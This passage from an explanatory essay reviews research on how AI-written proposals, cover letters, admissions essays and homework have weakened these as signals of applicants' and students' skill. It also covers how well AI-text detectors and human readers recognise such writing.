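| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut equal to one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Price cut equal to one standard deviation of reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Rise in chance of a five-star finish, per point of tailoring | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
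| Rise in chance of a five-star finish, per doubling of time spent | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Proposals became more tailored on average, and those from the site's own tool had an average tailoring score of 11.9. The spread of scores also grew, so proposals didn't all become alike. But each point of tailoring had about 65% less effect on hiring. Because scores were more spread out, a standard deviation of tailoring lost only about 42% of its dollar value. The 42% figure is the fairer one, because in Cowgill and colleagues' model of pitches, each point can count for less even when assessors are learning more.

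The five-star ratings are better evidence that information disappeared. After ChatGPT's release, the relationship between tailoring and five-star ratings was indistinguishable from zero. That estimate comes from only 1,659 hired freelancers, but even the top of its margin of error is about half the earlier figure. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from proposals. Among letters written with the site's tool, those that took longer scored slightly lower for tailoring.

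A comparison across several years can't prove that AI was responsible. The number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have changed the kinds of coding that people outsource. But the timing is consistent with AI being the cause. Before ChatGPT, three extra points of tailoring were associated with a 30–40% higher chance of winning a job. That figure began falling soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and reached about 10% after the site launched its own tool.

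### Individual gains and a weaker signal

Cui and colleagues studied that launch more closely, using applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only freelancers on the more expensive membership plans got the tool, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design. This method takes the change in outcomes among people who got the tool and subtracts the change among people who didn't, which estimates what would have happened anyway.

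The main difficulty was that OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool launched, and freelancers who pay for better memberships may also have been quicker to use GPT-4. Cui and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to affect the two groups differently but assumed that the difference had settled within a month. This adjustment halves the tool's estimated effect on callbacks (private chats that employers start with applicants).

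After the adjustment, access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7%. Because many people with access didn't use it, the implied gain for a letter generated with the tool is larger, at 3.56 points, about half the base rate. Cui and colleagues describe the result as significant only at the 10% level, though the estimate is slightly more than twice its standard error, which would normally make it significant at 5%. The effect faded after two months, and the estimates for job offers were too imprecise to be useful.

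Some of the gain probably came from callbacks that would otherwise have gone to other freelancers. If an employer chats with a freelancer who has the tool instead of one who doesn't, callbacks rise among those with the tool and fall among those without it, and the estimated effect includes both changes.

Meanwhile, the letters were becoming less useful to employers. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by counting the words a letter shares with the job post, giving more weight to unusual ones. Across all 5.5 million applications, the relationship between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%. The relationship with job offers weakened by 79%. Cui and colleagues call these relationships correlations, but they are slopes, which measure how much the chance of a callback or offer rises with each unit of tailoring. Tailoring also became more varied, so the loss of information was probably smaller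 than 51%.

Only about 17% of the letters sent after the launch came from the tool. In Cui and colleagues' model, a minority of letters can devalue the rest because employers can't tell which letters had help. Employers therefore mark down every letter by the size of the AI boost multiplied by the chance that the letter received it. They mark down the best letters most, because those are the most likely to have had help.

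The tool raised a letter's tailoring by about 1.4 standard deviations. A rough calculation with the model suggests that if 17% of letters got a boost that large, the slope would fall by about a fifth. The observed fall was much larger, perhaps because some freelancers also used ChatGPT directly. The model also gives everyone the same boost, but freelancers who had written more generic letters gained more from the tool. Those one standard deviation below average gained about twice as much as those one standard deviation above. This negative covariance between skill and boost would weaken the signal further.

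Employers relied more on past reviews, which the site condenses into a score that also decides the order in which they see applicants. This shift was small in the months after the launch. The relationship between the review score and callbacks strengthened by 5%, and the relationship with job offers didn't change. Galdin and Silbert's figures, which run a year later, show a larger shift, with the value of one standard deviation of reputation rising from $28 to $46. This favors established freelancers over newcomers, who have no reviews and for whom a careful proposal was one of the few ways to stand out.

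Some freelancers did edit the tool's drafts, and those who had written more tailored letters before the launch spent longer on editing. When Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same person, an extra 3.5 minutes of editing was associated with a 0.31 percentage point increase in the chance of a job offer, or about half the average rate. They warn that the editing may not have caused the increase, since people probably spend more time on jobs that suit them.

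The result is still worth comparing with Galdin and Silbert's finding that AI-assisted letters scored lower for tailoring when they took longer to write. Perhaps freelancers cut phrases that the tool had copied from the job post and added details that neither team's measure captures.

### A simulated market without proposals

Neither set of results shows whether employers ended up hiring worse people. Galdin and Silbert tried to find out by simulating the market of 2021 and 2022 with the proposals removed. For the simulation, they estimated each freelancer's ability from the time spent on applications.

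In their model, a freelancer chooses a bid *b* and an amount of effort *e*, knowing that doing the job would cost them *c*. Effort costs e²/(2·exp(a)), where *a* is ability, so the same effort costs an able freelancer less. If *P* is the chance of winning the job, the freelancer chooses the bid and effort that maximise

P × (b − c) − e²/(2·exp(a))

At the best level of effort, the gain from slightly more effort equals its cost:

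(b − c) × (increase in P per unit of effort) = e/exp(a)

Galdin and Silbert estimated the left side of the equation from data on who won jobs and, since they also observed *e*, could solve for *a*. Suppose two freelancers stand to gain equally from another minute's work, but one stops after 30 seconds and the other after two minutes. The second must find effort easier, and the formula puts their ability higher by the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. According to the estimates, employers would pay about $21 for that difference.

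Ability in this sense varied widely, with one standard deviation worth $52 to employers. Its correlation with the tailoring of proposals was 0.55, so tailoring explained about 30% (0.55 squared) of the variation in ability. Part of this correlation comes from the method, because it uses effort to estimate ability, and effort also produces tailoring. Reputation, country and speed of applying together explained only 3% of the variation.

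In the simulation, freelancers can't write proposals and compete only on price. Compared with the market that had proposals:

- Employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.
- The average winning bid falls by 5%, from $108 to $103.
- Freelancers lose 4% of their total gains from the market, while employers gain slightly, because lower prices make up for weaker hires.
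- Total gains fall by 1%.

Able freelancers tend to have higher costs, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so price competition hurts them. Those with both the highest ability and the highest costs lose the most, and their hiring falls by 24%.

This is a counterfactual: nobody observed these hires. It depends on several assumptions, some of which probably exaggerate the damage.

- Proposals carry no information at all. In the real market of 2024, a standard deviation of tailoring was still worth $15.
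- Time spent reveals ability in the way the formula says. Galdin and Silbert corrected for some people working faster than others, but they had no separate test of skill.
- Nothing else changes. The jobs, the applicants and the difficulty of the work all stay as they were before ChatGPT.
- Employers find no new source of information, and they don't treat a low bid as a warning sign.
- Each job stands alone. In practice newcomers may bid low to earn their first reviews. Galdin and Silbert think this is why their estimates imply that more than a quarter of freelancers would pay to be hired.

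The real market looks much less disrupted than the simulated one. In Galdin and Silbert's data, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate after ChatGPT's release, and freelancers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate. Cui and colleagues also found no change in the share of jobs that led to a chat, a hire or a completed project. The simulation predicts more competition on price, but the lowest bidder won only 16% of filled jobs, down from 24%. That drop is hard to interpret because the lowest bidder also had twice as many rivals. None of these figures measures whether the mix of hired freelancers changed, which is what the simulation is about.

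In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could replace the lost signal with live conversations, tests or short trial contracts, such as hiring someone for the first 10% of a job. Trials show skill directly but cost far more than reading a cover letter.

### Better letters but no more interviews

Graduates who apply to large companies write longer letters than freelancers do, and recruiters read them for motivation as well as skill. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues ran two experiments on such letters for *Labor Market Signals*. In spring 2024 they recruited 137 students at the Dutch universities of Tilburg and Utrecht. Each student had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. About half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT (the free GPT-3.5 version) after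 a ten-minute lesson on prompting. The others got a guide to LinkedIn and no access to AI.

Two recruiters from the chosen company marked each letter without knowing that some students had used ChatGPT. The paper, *Labor market signals* (2026), is in press at the *Journal of Labor Economics*.

ChatGPT raised the letters' overall marks by 0.22 standard deviations, and the weakest letters improved most. Yet recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview the student. Abbas Nejad and colleagues attribute this to which parts of the letters improved. The openings and closings got better, but recruiters' interest in an interview depended mostly on the motivation section and on how clearly the letter was written, neither of which improved measurably. About 70% of the students had asked ChatGPT to write or improve the motivation section.

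ChatGPT didn't make the letters clearer. It cut spelling and grammar errors by more than a third, but it also used longer words, and the letters scored 12% lower on a standard measure of reading ease.

I find the explanation plausible, but 137 students is too few to confirm it.

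## Admissions essays to a public policy master's programme

The recruiters who marked the Dutch students' letters didn't know that ChatGPT was involved. Admissions officers at a large American public policy master's programme had more reason to look for it, because from 2023 every applicant had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) analyses the 7,462 applications that the programme received from 2020 to 2025. ChatGPT came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so the study treats applications from the first three years as written without it.

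Each applicant writes at least five essays of 250 to 500 words on subjects such as their motives and their plans for public service. Isley and colleagues ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted an essay as AI-written only when the software gave it that label with high confidence.

| Year of application | Applicants with at least one AI-written essay | Share of all essays |
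|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 29.4% |

The first three rows are in effect the detector's false-alarm rates, and they are low. In 2025 the figure was 69.3% for international applicants and 38.6% for domestic ones. It was only weakly related to test scores, so AI use wasn't concentrated among weak candidates.

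GPTZero's "AI written" label also covers human drafts that an AI has rewritten. The 56% therefore includes heavy polishing as well as full generation, and the programme banned both.

### Cleaner prose, much the same substance

Isley and colleagues measured quality by having a language model grade every essay from 1 to 5 on grammar, style, clarity, response to the prompt, voice, commitment to public service, and leadership. For example, an essay with at most one surface error gets 5 for grammar, and one with eleven or more gets 1.

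They then combined the seven grades into one score, as an admissions officer would. Five officers from the programme each rated up to 100 real essays on a six-point scale, and they used a regression to find the weights that best reproduced the officers' ratings. Response to the prompt counted most, at 0.48 points per grade, while grammar and style counted about 0.21 each. The combined score has a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average rating, but the correlation is probably lower for new essays because the weights were fitted to these ones.

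After ChatGPT's release, the essays' grades for grammar, style and clarity rose sharply. By 2025 international applicants had gained roughly twice as much on these as domestic applicants, even after adjusting for changes in who applied. The other four grades rose much less, and three of them (leadership, public service and response to the prompt) had started rising before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused those increases. A language model graded the essays and may overrate prose that another language model wrote.

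Isley and colleagues don't estimate how much less the officers could learn from a well-written essay, but there is some evidence from elsewhere. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, studied 81,663 applications to a selective American university from 2020 to 2024. In the early years, admitted applicants used a slightly more varied vocabulary and more complex sentences than rejected ones. By 2024 the difference had largely disappeared, and most of the narrowing came after 2023.

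### The estimated penalty

In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a drop of 7.7 percentage points in an applicant's chance of admission. Isley and colleagues exclude the 2025 decisions because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

Most of that gap reflects who the AI users were. To separate the two, Isley and colleagues turned each application file into about 400 measures, including grades in particular courses, years of public service and the warmth of recommendation letters. They then used double machine learning, which works as follows:

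1. A model predicts, from an applicant's measures alone, how many of their essays will be AI-written. Call the prediction D̂ and the true number D.
2. A second model predicts the applicant's chance of admission, Ŷ, from the same measures. The outcome Y is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection.
3. The estimated effect of one more AI-written essay is Σ(D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ(D − D̂)².

Suppose one model predicts that an applicant will submit one AI-written essay, and the other predicts a 30% chance of a place. If the applicant submits three and is rejected, the differences between the actual and predicted values are +2 and −0.3. The estimate is negative if applicants with more AI essays than predicted tend to do worse than predicted. Both models are random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and can capture patterns that a simple regression would miss. Each applicant's predictions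 come from forests trained on other applicants, so the forests can't just reproduce outcomes from their training data.

The estimated penalty is 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay. Applicants who used AI had 2.32 such essays on average, so the average user lost about 3.5 points. After further adjusting for essay quality, the penalty rises to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 in total. This suggests that better prose helped these applicants a little and that something else hurt them more. Pangram, a rival detector, gives similar figures (1.6 and 2.2).

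The 2.6 is harder to interpret than the 1.5. AI raises the quality score, so an AI user's own draft would probably have been worse than that of a non-user with the same score. If officers could sense that from something the measures missed, the calculation would wrongly attribute the effect on their judgement to AI. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, and Isley and colleagues offer the 2.6 only as a descriptive check.

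Omitted factors could also affect the 1.5. The data are unusually strong in that the researchers had every document the officers saw, so any omitted factor that swayed a decision must have been somewhere in the file. But a few hundred measures can't capture a whole file. For example, an applicant might rely on a chatbot because their plans are vague, and the officers might reject the applicant for the same reason. The researchers' measures removed four-fifths of the raw gap, so better ones could plausibly remove some of the rest.

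### Could the officers tell?

The programme didn't screen essays with a detector, so it could penalise AI use only if readers recognised it. Isley and colleagues tested whether they could, using the same five officers and the same essays, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. Four officers read all 100 essays and one read 60, which gave 460 ratings. Besides quality, they rated how likely each essay was to be AI-written, from 1 ("very likely human") to 6 ("very likely AI").

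The five officers' AUC (area under the curve) was 0.70. This is the chance that an officer gave a randomly chosen AI-written essay a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The officers were scored against GPTZero's classifications because nobody knows for certain who wrote the essays. One of the five gave almost every essay a 2.

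An AUC of 0.70 is of limited use when most essays are human-written. The published figures imply that officers suspected about 70% of the AI-written essays and a third of the human ones. In the real 2024 pool, GPTZero labelled only 22% of essays AI-written. At the same rates of suspicion, around six in ten of the essays officers suspected would be ones GPTZero had not labelled AI-written.

The officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written. Each step up the suspicion scale was associated with a drop of about 0.11 points on the six-point quality scale, after adjusting for the machine's quality score, the applicant's background and GPTZero's label. The label itself made no measurable difference to the ratings.

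This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the low ratings. The same person gave both ratings, one after the other, and an officer may suspect that a machine wrote an essay because it is dull. Still, the result fits the admissions penalty. As fluent prose became a weaker guide to the applicant, officers seem to have started considering whether an essay reads like AI.

### What the new signal measures

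How well people recognise AI text depends heavily on the reader. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-presentations and were right 50–52% of the time, which is about chance. Training helped little. In a study included in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent users was almost perfect on 300 articles. These users often pointed to words such as "vibrant" and "crucial". Any penalty an applicant faces for using AI may therefore depend on how much the admissions officer reading the essay uses ChatGPT.

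Whether assessors suspect AI use may also depend on how well the applicant hides it. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, gave 21 people the same chatbot to write opinion pieces and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. Judges then saw one piece from each group and picked the one they thought was human. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time, although both groups had mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. The effect is small and comes from very few writers. If it is real, assessors are more likely to suspect careless AI users than careful ones.

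People's own writing can also read like AI. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed 940 people human-written press releases attributed to invented freelancers. The researchers had made half of them sound more like AI by adding wordy phrases and rarer synonyms. When participants strongly suspected AI, they rated their willingness to hire the freelancer at about 40 out of 100, against 70 to 80 when they didn't. They suspected men more than women (42% against 35%) and, less clearly, freelancers with East Asian names and photos more than white freelancers. Black and white freelancers fared about the same, and suspicion did not harm any group more than another.

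The evidence on income is more worrying. Lee and colleagues estimated how closely each essay's wording resembled AI text. Among applicants with equal credentials, an essay at their threshold for high AI use was associated with 11% lower odds of admission for most, and 22% lower odds for those whose application fee the university had waived because of financial need. They note that this is a correlation. One possible explanation is that readers distrust a polished essay more when it doesn't match the rest of the file, and have no such reason to distrust a fluent essay from an applicant who attended an expensive school. Richer applicants can also pay for coaching. Education Week (2024) reported that admissions coaches typically charge $60 to $349 an hour, and a researcher it interviewed called the different treatment of coaching and AI a "double standard".

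### Detectors and lightly polished text

Admissions offices could use AI-detection software instead of guessing. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants, asks offices that use such software to be open about doing so. The best detectors now very rarely mistake untouched human text for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human documents in English, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given a simple prompt, flagged one.

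Polished human text is much harder, and the published error rates range from 3% to 80%:

| | What the AI was told to do | Pangram: untouched | Pangram: polished | GPTZero: untouched | GPTZero: polished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Feizi | Make "extremely minor" edits | 0% | 43% | 7.5% | 65% |
| Karr and colleagues | Improve the prose, sound more human | 0% | 64% | 0% | 38% |
| Saha and colleagues | Fix grammar, flow and clarity, keep the meaning | 0% | 3.1% | 1% | 3.4% |

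The alarming figures in the top row need careful reading. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, took 300 human texts, such as blog posts and emails, and had five language models polish them to specified degrees. The figures in the table are for Llama 2, an old model whose edits were the easiest to spot. Detectors score each text from 0 to 1, and Saha and Feizi chose to count anything above 0.01 for Pangram or 0.03 for GPTZero as AI. Those cut-offs worked best at separating purely human from purely AI text, but they are very strict on anything in between.

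*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used the more usual cut-off of 0.5 on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. Its instruction to the AI was the loosest of the three and didn't limit it to corrections. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025 the rates were higher still, at 80% and 49%, but some of those authors may already have used AI.

The closest match to Ines's request is *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), by a different Saha. The study tested polished versions of old reviews of scientific papers and counted only those that the detector labelled fully "AI". Reviews edited in the style of the grammar checker Grammarly almost never got that label. Reviews got it much more often when the instructions didn't tell the model to preserve the content,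 partly because the model then added content of its own. The master's programme receives about 6,000 essays a year. If every applicant polished their essay, a rule that allowed light polishing and relied on GPTZero could, at a 3% error rate, wrongly flag about 200 of them.

Newer tools try to treat polished text as its own category. In *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector that does this judged at most 3% of polished reviews to be AI-generated. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), the method that most accurately separated edited from generated text (93%) was the worst at separating edited from human text (70%). The categories also have no agreed boundary. Desai and colleagues' benchmarks count a text as AI prose if a model has written or changed any of it, and in one of them the lightest edits changed 2% of the words. Pangram counts a text as AI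 prose only when the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers left it out of that comparison.

AI detectors used to pose a greater risk to people writing in a second language. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by Chinese students, against 5% of essays by American schoolchildren. Al Ali and colleagues found no such bias among newer detectors in Czech, and Isley and colleagues found none against international applicants in the essays from before ChatGPT. Some free tools are still useless for this purpose. *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that several flagged over 99% of academic writing by non-native speakers.

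Together these tests suggest that GPTZero missed most applicants who asked only for grammar corrections. Those applicants are in Isley and colleagues' comparison group, so the estimated penalty is weak evidence about light polishing.

Desai and colleagues also asked models who came up with the ideas in a text. Claude Fable 5.2 credited a person for 99% of human texts that AI had rewritten or polished, but it also wrongly credited a person for 11% of fully AI-written texts. If a programme reads essays to learn about applicants' motives, who came up with the ideas is more relevant than who chose the words.

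### A broken promise and an intention to deceive

Everyone who used AI in these applications broke a promise they had signed, but the admissions office had no system for finding or punishing violations, so any penalty came from individual readers. For a penalty to be a judgment of an applicant's honesty, the reader would have to know that the applicant used AI and understood that the use was forbidden. An essay's style is weak evidence of AI use and no evidence that the applicant knew it was forbidden. Someone with Ines's English may well think of a grammar fix as a spell-check.

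The officers' scores look more like dislike or punishment of suspected AI use than lower trust in the essays, although this rests on only 22 ratings. The essays they rated "very likely AI" already had low scores from the machine, and the officers scored them lower still. An officer who merely trusted an essay less, because AI-written essays reveal less about the person, would have moved its author towards the average. Dawson and colleagues would call that a matter of validity, not an accusation.

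By 2025 a majority of applicants had at least one AI-written essay. When most people break a rule, breaking it is weak evidence that someone is unusually dishonest. The best argument for some penalty is that the other applicants kept their promise and had to compete with cleaner prose. Without a detector, they relied for protection on officers who were wrong about roughly three essays in ten.

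## University grades and homework after ChatGPT

A grade certifies what a student can do, and employers and graduate schools read transcripts for much the same reasons that admissions officers read essays. Most students do some of their work at home and some in an exam hall, so researchers can compare the two, which they could not do for the master's programme.

University records don't separate polishing from full generation, so the effects described here come from AI help of every kind. Mathematics homework has almost nothing to polish, so AI help there usually means help with the answer.

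### More A grades in writing and coding courses

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied a large, selective public university in Texas. State law requires public universities to post their syllabuses online, and this one also publishes its grades. Chirikov followed 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025, with 507,076 enrolments in total.

A language model read each course's syllabus for autumn 2022, which came out three months before ChatGPT, and listed the tasks that students had to do. A course's exposure to AI is the share of those tasks that involve writing or coding. The average was 24%, nearly all of it writing. Chirikov then fitted this equation:

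share of A grades = course's usual level + year's usual level + β × exposure (from 2023 onwards) + error

The course's usual level accounts for lasting differences between courses, such as lenient grading in a department, and the year's usual level accounts for anything that affected the whole university. β is the extra change in exposed courses after ChatGPT. Before then, grades in more and less exposed courses had moved together.

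The estimate of β was 0.13, meaning that the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in a course made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in a course with none. For the average course, this works out to about 3 extra points. The actual share of A grades rose from 44% in 2022 to 48% in 2025. The extra A grades came mostly from students who would otherwise have got an A− or a B+.

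Grades could have risen because students learned more with AI's help, because stronger students moved into exposed courses, or because AI did some of the graded work. Better learning and stronger students should raise exam marks as well as homework marks, whereas AI can most easily raise marks on unsupervised work. Chirikov therefore split the courses by how much homework counted towards the grade. Where it counted for 30% or less, the estimated rise for a fully exposed course was 2 points, indistinguishable from zero. Where it counted for more, the estimated rise was 18 points.

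Chirikov interprets the rise in grades as a loss of information, because if students had simply improved, they should have done better in exams too. An A in a homework-heavy writing course now partly reflects the AI tool, and an employer reading the transcript can't tell how much.

The evidence for this is indirect, because Chirikov observed neither students' AI use nor their skill. The spread of grades within exposed courses also narrowed, but it narrowed about as much in courses with little homework as in courses with a lot, so AI-assisted homework is a poor explanation for the narrowing.

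Chirikov also ran the analysis with oral presentations in place of writing and coding, reasoning that AI helps less with them, and found no significant rise in A grades. This check is weak because the estimate of 6 points had a standard error of 9, so the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 24. That range includes the 13 points found for writing and coding.

Other explanations remain possible. Students who get AI feedback on their drafts might become better essayists, and the improvement would show only in courses that set essays and few exams. Lecturers may have become more generous with take-home work because they suspected AI use but couldn't prove it. They may also have changed how much homework counts, which the study would miss because Chirikov measured homework's weight only in 2022. All the data come from one university, although Chirikov cites an Israeli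 study that also found rising grades in courses with take-home assessment.

### What a falling correlation measures

To find out directly whether homework has become a worse guide to skill, researchers need a second measurement that AI can't have influenced. A proctored exam is the usual choice. The correlation between homework and exam marks then shows how well one predicts the other. Here is an invented class of five, with three versions of their homework marks:

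| Student | Proctored exam | Homework, no AI | Homework, everyone gains 5 | Homework, only A uses AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 65 | 95 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 75 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 90 | 95 | 90 |
| Correlation with exam | | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in exam marks that homework marks can predict. Without AI, the share is 75%. It stays at 75% if everyone's homework improves by five marks, because the differences between students are the same. If only student A hands in a chatbot's work, it drops below 1%. A teacher using homework to guess exam marks could then do little better than guess the class average of 60 for everyone.

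In Kane's chain of inferences, this is a failure of the second step, from the score to general ability.

A low correlation has other causes besides AI, though. Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, use a standard model in which an exam score is the student's command of the material plus luck on the day. If command has a standard deviation of σ across the class and luck has a standard deviation of τ, two honest exams should have a correlation of

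σ² / (σ² + τ²)

With the assumed values of 12 and 7 points, the correlation is 144/193, or about 0.75. It is lower if the two assessments test different things. It also falls if most marks are close to 100, because students' marks then differ little.

A correlation between unsupervised and proctored marks is hard to interpret without a baseline. Topaz and Bahl report one from the pandemic, before students had modern AI assistants, when a large American university moved its exams online without supervision. Across 18 courses and about 2,000 students, marks on those exams had a correlation of 0.59 with the same students' proctored results. The researchers concluded that cheating was either rare or ineffective. A critic replied that the unsupervised marks were 0.4 standard deviations higher. Both findings can be true, because adding five marks to every student's score raises the average without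 changing the correlation.

### Homework against exams in mathematics and programming

*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compares homework with proctored exams in 11 classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Each range below covers the classes in one course.

| Course, 2025 | Homework average | Final exam average | Homework–final correlation | Midterm–final correlation |
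|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Calculus (2 classes) | 97 to 99 | 73 to 76 | 0.41 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Linear Algebra, spring (4) | 94 to 100 | 58 to 79 | −0.18 to 0.52 | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| Linear Algebra, autumn (3) | 91 to 100 | 49 to 51 | 0.25 to 0.47 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Calculus III (2) | 97 to 99 | 53 to 57 | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

The last two columns give the most useful comparison. The midterm was also proctored, and midterm scores predicted final exam scores better than homework scores did in 9 of the 11 classes. The average correlations with the final were 0.56 for the midterm and 0.35 for homework.

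That fits the idea that AI has weakened homework as a signal, but the study has no data from before ChatGPT, and homework averages near 100 would predict exam scores poorly in any year. Wang and colleagues put the most emphasis on the negative correlation in one Linear Algebra class, which they call a "smoking gun" for dependence on AI. With 25 to 30 students, a measured correlation of −0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.2, so it is very weak evidence. The Linear Algebra final also changed from mostly computation in spring to mostly concepts in autumn, which could by itself explain why the gap between homework and exam scores grew.

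Wang and colleagues add a third measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points by which marks would have to move to turn the spread of homework marks into the spread of exam marks. They use it to detect a class splitting into students who understand and students who don't. But when exam marks are lower than homework marks across the whole range, the distance equals the difference between the two averages. The two figures agree to within a point in all 11 classes, so the distance adds no information here.

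In the study, some classes did homework online and others handed in full handwritten solutions, which students can copy from an AI. Neither format clearly brought homework results closer to exam results.

Racovan, May and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, do have earlier years to compare with. They analysed a C programming course at Purdue University in spring 2020 and every spring from 2022 to 2026, with the same instructor and similar exams. Students work on a university server that saves a copy of their code each time they test it. Argus, the researchers' software, searches those saved copies for signs of AI use and adds them into a score. The signs include:

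- C features that the course doesn't teach and the task doesn't need
- comments that mention an AI model by name
- at least 30 new lines appearing at 15 or more lines a minute
- a whole assignment finished in an implausibly short time

| Spring | Average Argus score | Correlation with proctored exams |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | +0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near 0 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near 0 |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
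| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

In 2020, students who wrote unusual C were, if anything, slightly better than average, perhaps because they had earlier programming experience. By 2026, students whose code had the same features tended to do poorly on the exam. The 2020 figure is based on one exam and on scores that barely varied, so the change from a positive to a negative relationship matters less than its steep fall after 2023.

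The correlation doesn't show that AI use caused the poor exam results, since students who were already struggling may have turned to AI more. The researchers built the score by testing AI models on past assignments, so it could understate AI use in 2023 and 2024 if older models wrote in a different style.

In 2026 three staff members reviewed the highest-scoring students by hand and found strong evidence against 267 of 584, or 46%. Those students averaged 62% in the exams, compared with 74% for the rest. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69%, and those with eight or more averaged 54%. The reviewers cleared only 4 of the top 150 students, because those 4 had bursts of code that came from the assignment sheet or advanced features that looked like real experience.

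Much of this evidence exists only in the saved intermediate versions. Racovan and colleagues found that these versions often show more of these signs than the final submission, and that some scores drop sharply just before the deadline, apparently because students remove suspicious code. Older software that detects copying between students flagged only two or three cases per assignment, far fewer than in earlier years.

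### Faster answers, and weaker ones under supervision

The largest study covers ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points or lines on an interactive graph. A change in students or teaching that made everyone faster should have sped up both kinds. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to do word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, and there was no change for ten-year-olds.

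They then examined the placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student may enter. Some students sit it at a testing centre and others at home.

| Word problems relative to graph problems, after ChatGPT | Unsupervised | Proctored |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | down 12% | no detectable change |
| Odds of a correct answer | up 85% | down 25% |

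The lower row uses extra questions that the software assigns at random, so its usual adjustment of difficulty to each student can't bias the result. If 60% of students would have answered a word problem correctly before ChatGPT, the estimated changes in odds imply that about 74% would now do so at home and 53% under supervision. A college that relies on unsupervised scores would therefore see improvement even though proctored scores have fallen.

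The two figures in that row are based on 3,223 and 6,698 answers, a small part of the 12 million in the timing data, and the 25% could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. The students whose learning times fell are not the same people who took the placement test, so nobody has traced an individual from faster homework to a worse result. Rismanchian and colleagues also did not observe AI use. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a change in teaching or in students that would raise scores at home and lower them at the testing centre.

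### What one class's scores can prove

In 2026, a drop from unsupervised to supervised results became national news. After a shooting on campus, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave a closed-book midterm as a take-home exam. Students had an eleven-hour window for the two-hour exam. The class of 86 averaged 96, while earlier classes had averaged 65 to 80. Many students proved one result with the same roundabout argument, which ChatGPT also produced when Serrano gave it the question.

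Serrano announced that the final would be proctored, and that the midterm wouldn't count if the two sets of marks didn't match. Twenty-seven students then dropped the course or skipped the final. The other 59 averaged 95.7 on the midterm and 48.8 on the final. Serrano said publicly that at least 50 students had used AI.

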